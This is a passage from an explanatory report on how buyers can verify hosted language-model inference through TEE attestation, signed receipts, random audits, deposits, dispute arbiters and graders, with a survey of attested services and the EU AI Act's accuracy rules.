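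| Listing | Weights hash, number format, settings, price and remedies | Contract |
| Attested session | An encrypted connection to the approved program | Hardware |
| Receipt | A signed record of the request, answer, model, token counts and charge | Hardware for the counts, contract for the prices |
| Audit | A check of randomly chosen receipts | Arbiter |
| Dispute | A ruling on a complaint | Arbiter |
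| Remedy | A refund, or a share of the seller's deposit | Contract, enforced by whoever holds the money |

First, an independent evaluator runs the test under rules that prevent the seller from publishing only its best result. The listing then links the model's name to the hash of the tested weights. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) uses a similar registry, which stores the valid measurements for each model name so that a program can reject any others.

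Buyers and sellers also need a record of what they agreed for each request. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes one for a network of people who rent out their own GPUs. Before work starts, the gateway signs a job envelope containing the weights hash, software versions, settings, price, deadline and a salted hash of the input. The buyer and the worker each keep a copy. When the answer is ready, the worker and gateway sign a receipt, and the payment goes into a waiting period. The design doesn't need TEEs, but a seller with one could add the attestation report to the same documents.

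Audits deter cheating only if the seller can't predict them. In Lin and Zhang's scheme, the envelope names a future public random value. The value appears only after the deadline for logging receipts, and the network audits a job if

hash(receipt, random value) / 2²⁵⁶ < audit rate

Anyone can repeat this calculation, so the network can't secretly spare its favourite sellers.

A program can settle some complaints by itself. For example, it refunds the buyer if the signed weights hash differs from the one in the listing. A complaint about a late answer needs evidence from outside the TEE. If the model scores only 70% on the buyer's own questions, the buyer has no claim under this listing, because the seller promised 80% on a different test.

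An arbiter has to settle the remaining disputes. In *EigenAI* (2026), a disputed receipt goes to a committee chosen in proportion to members' deposits. Each member repeats the computation inside an attested enclave, and a supermajority of, for example, two-thirds decides whether the output matches byte for byte. If it doesn't, the seller forfeits its deposit, and the challenger and committee members receive shares of it. This works only if the computation is exactly repeatable, which ordinary serving software doesn't guarantee.

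*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* reduces the arbiter's work by having the two parties compare their computations layer by layer, then multiplication by multiplication, until they find the first step where they disagree. The arbiter repeats only that step. In *VeriLLM* (2025), verifiers vote. If they don't reach a majority, any of them can later prove an error cryptographically and collect a bounty.

Buyers can cheat too. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024) considers a buyer who waits until the seller has started work, then falsely reports that attestation failed and backs out. To prevent this, the paper makes the buyer confirm the attestation result before the computation begins. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* requires challengers to put up a deposit of their own.

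### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit deters a single act of cheating if the expected loss exceeds the gain. *EigenAI* expresses this as

(1 − π) × gain − π × deposit < 0

π is the chance that someone successfully challenges the answer. If π is 1%, a seller that could gain $1 must deposit more than $99.

Lin and Zhang use the seller's unpaid earnings as most of the deposit, so a newcomer doesn't need much capital. Their condition for each job is

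audit rate × detection rate × (bond + unpaid earnings) ≥ gain from cheating

A worker who completes 2,000 jobs a day at 1 cent each and waits seven days to be paid has $140 in unpaid earnings to lose. If cheating saves at most 1 cent per job and an audit detects it 90% of the time, the network needs to audit only one job in 12,600. Lin and Zhang double this rate for safety, to about one audit every three days. A busier worker has more unpaid earnings to lose, so the network can audit a smaller share of their jobs and the number of audits per day stays the same.

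They assume that cheating never saves more than the payment for the job, which holds as long as honest work is profitable. At the published prices of BeeNet, a prototype of their network, a GPU owner earns 5.6 cents per million output tokens. Lin and Zhang estimate that electricity for those tokens would cost 7.8 cents if the GPU handled one request at a time and 1.9 cents if it handled enough at once to generate four times as many tokens per second. So an owner with little traffic would lose money by working honestly.

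False accusations set a stricter limit. If an audit wrongly convicts honest workers at rate f and catches cheats at rate d, then an audit rate high enough to deter cheating will cost an honest worker at least this share of income:

(gain from cheating / payment) × f / d

With a gain equal to the full payment, f = 1% and d = 90%, an honest worker would lose at least 1.1% of income. If workers will accept a loss of at most 1%, no audit rate works. A longer waiting period doesn't help, because it raises the penalty for both honest and dishonest workers.

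This is a serious problem for policing quantization with outside tests. The tests described earlier flagged 8-bit copies hardly more often than the genuine model, so f/d would be close to 1. If serving an 8-bit copy saved 20% of the payment, deterring it would cost honest sellers about 20% of their income. A signed weights hash is a much better test because an honest seller's program always reports the correct hash. A seller that has stolen its processor's signing key could still forge the hash, so the marketplace should also have other operators repeat some of the work.

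*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) points out that a deposit large enough to deter one false answer may not deter a provider that answers thousands or millions of requests as partial penalties shrink its deposit. Suppose a provider has a $200 deposit, saves 1 cent each time it cheats and gets caught once in 1,000 attempts. Each time it is caught, it loses 10% of its remaining deposit. The expected penalty for cheating is 2 cents at first. After seven penalties, the deposit has fallen to about $96 and the expected penalty to slightly less than the 1 cent saved, so cheating is profitable from then on.

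Lin and Zhang avoid this by taking the whole deposit and suspending the worker. The worker can return under a new name, but it starts again with no unpaid earnings and faces frequent audits. A worker with 2,000 jobs a day would face about 21 audits before its unpaid earnings reached their normal level.

### Attested services on sale in 2026

Several companies sell access to open models running in TEEs. Phala's *Private Inference* offers text, speech and image models, with a signed receipt for each response. Its gateway also forwards requests to other attested providers, including Tinfoil, NEAR AI and Chutes, and returns their evidence in a common format. Phala began offering attested models through OpenRouter in April 2025, according to *Secure, Privacy & Verifiable LLMs with GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter!* (2025).

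Phala, citing OpenRouter's public figures, reports that its models processed 648,000 tokens on OpenRouter on November 11, 2026. A server with eight B200s could generate that many in about two minutes. OpenRouter handles about 10 trillion tokens a day, so Phala's share was roughly one token in 15 million. Phala also reports more than 18 billion tokens for OpenRouter's enterprise customers but gives no time period. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a third-party tracker, shows no Phala traffic in late November, although it may be missing data. On this evidence, few OpenRouter customers choose Phala, though other attested providers have traffic of their own.

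OpenRouter lists 20 models from Phala. It also lets customers restrict requests to providers with a zero-data-retention policy. This is easier to use than attestation, but relies on the providers' policies rather than proof from their hardware.

*Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, runs automatic daily checks on the evidence from several of these services and adds manual reviews. In May 2026, it reported that Phala's own models on the RedPill gateway ran on a development version of the operating system. The measured start-up script installed a login key supplied by the operator, so the operator could log in to a machine that was supposed to exclude it, even though attestation succeeded. Phala now advertises that the host has no such access.

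The registry also describes a substitution on NEAR AI's service. On May 5, a buyer's software requested DeepSeek V3.1, but the response came from Qwen3.5 122B. The software caught this by comparing the model name in the evidence with the one it had requested. A buyer who checked only that the hardware was genuine would have missed it. The registry doesn't establish whether the substitution was deliberate.

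Chutes' *Private inference* warns customers that software that only checks the format of attestation evidence, which the service returns on request, hasn't verified any signatures. Chutes also tells customers to check a separate field in its live catalogue rather than rely on the letters "TEE" in a model's name. Ten of the 18 models listed on November 8, 2026, had those letters in their names.

The decentralized network 0G sells model access in three tiers. In the private tier, the model runs in a TEE and signs each response there. The standard tier offers no proof. 0G promises that a response in the verified tier "provably came from the real model", but this tier includes providers that run the model outside a TEE. For those providers, only 0G's relay is attested, so the evidence can show where the relay sent the request but not which model the provider ran.

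Among model developers, Cohere offers attestation for its encrypted service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock don't expose attested inference through their APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document it. Ansari rates the mechanism as near-term, meaning the technology exists but needs perhaps two to three years of integration or expansion.

| Service | Privacy | Identity of the model | Accuracy |
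|---|---|---|---|
| Phala | Main promise | Signed receipt tied to an attested session | Not certified |
| Chutes, models with TEEs | Main promise | Depends on evidence the customer must verify | Not certified |
| 0G, private tier | Main promise | Response signed inside the TEE | Not certified |
| 0G, verified tier with a relay | Protected only as far as the provider | Shows the route, not the model | Not certified |
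| Cohere | Main promise | Software measured, but no weights hash listed | Not certified |

These companies mainly sell privacy. Some of their evidence could also support a claim about which model answered, but none advertises an attested benchmark score. Customers can therefore find attested sessions and receipts, but not the certified accuracy Chrapek and colleagues proposed.

### Why providers might refuse or accept

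Customers can't make this change alone, because every hardware or cryptographic protection that Zhou and colleagues evaluated against a dishonest provider needs that provider's help. Many providers have reasons to refuse. Attestation reduces throughput somewhat and may require them to publish serving code that gives them an advantage over rivals. Song points out that attestation based on confidential GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a provider that uses those would have to move its models or go without this attestation. A provider that signs every answer also gives dissatisfied customers evidence to use against it. A large company with a good reputation may already be able to charge full price without these protections.

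Privacy is the strongest reason for providers to accept verification. A hospital or bank may refuse to send prompts to a service that can read them, and once a provider has built a service in a trusted execution environment (TEE) for such customers, adding a hash of the model's weights takes little extra work. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for private model services, adds less than 10% to the time a model spends processing a request, not counting the slowdown from the TEE itself.

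TEEs can also protect the seller's model weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design that keeps the weights encrypted until the machine passes attestation. A developer could then let customers or other companies run its model on their own servers with less risk of theft.

Small, unknown providers may gain the most from certificates because buyers have little reason to trust them otherwise. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) notes that a growing share of the market consists of small providers with less reputation to lose. Their certificates would be more convincing if they rented machines from a large cloud company instead of owning them.

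Gateways could make adoption easier by verifying every provider's evidence and showing only the providers that pass, which would help buyers who never check for themselves. But a gateway's incentives are mixed. OpenRouter charges a flat fee of about 5%, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), so it earns more when customers spend more, whether or not their provider is attested.

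### Who sets the tests

Certified scores help buyers compare sellers only if the sellers take the same test. A model's developer can set the test for other companies that serve its model, as Moonshot AI does for Kimi, but the developer competes with those companies. Nonprofits such as AVERI have no model to sell, but they need funding and access to secret weights.

*The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) proposes a commercial grader. It would generate new questions for each test so that models couldn't train on them, and hide similar questions among customers' requests to see whether quality had changed. About 0.05% of traffic would be enough for routine checks. The precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers set up in 1894 to test electrical products that homeowners couldn't judge.

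Under Sarantinos's rules, sellers never pay for their grades. The grader instead buys model access wholesale and resells it to customers at a higher price. This creates another conflict of interest, because the grader would profit from giving a cheap supplier a high grade and sending customers to it. Sarantinos expects competing graders and dissatisfied customers to prevent this, but also argues that customers have trouble judging answers. Running the tests in a TEE and publishing the scoring code would let outsiders check the grader's calculations, though not its choice of questions.

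Sarantinos would also simplify billing by charging customers per kilobyte of visible output, measured after compression with a standard program, and nothing for input or hidden reasoning. Customers could check the charge with one command, and providers couldn't earn more by inventing hidden tokens. Providers could still save money by cutting the reasoning short, so this pricing depends heavily on a grader that detects when answers get worse.

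### What the EU AI Act could require

The EU AI Act may create some legal demand for evidence of accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Under the article, the European Commission must also work with organisations such as measurement authorities to encourage the development of benchmarks, so public bodies could eventually help set the reference tests. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others.

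The accuracy duty falls on the company that sells the high-risk system, which may not be the company that runs the language model inside it. A business that builds a recruitment tool on a hosted model would have to state how accurately the tool screens applicants, which a certified MMLU score wouldn't show. The business would need to test the complete tool. It could then use a signed hash of the model's weights to detect when the model had changed and the test needed repeating.

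The Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply. A large customer could use that agreement to ask for attestation reports and advance notice of model updates, but a small one would probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.

None of this requires trusted hardware. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the AI Act, and found that none obliges providers to let customers check which model answered them or whether the token count on a bill is right. A recruitment company could probably meet its accuracy duty by repeating its own tests and getting the provider to promise in writing to give notice before changing the model. That promise would be much easier to get than an attested service.
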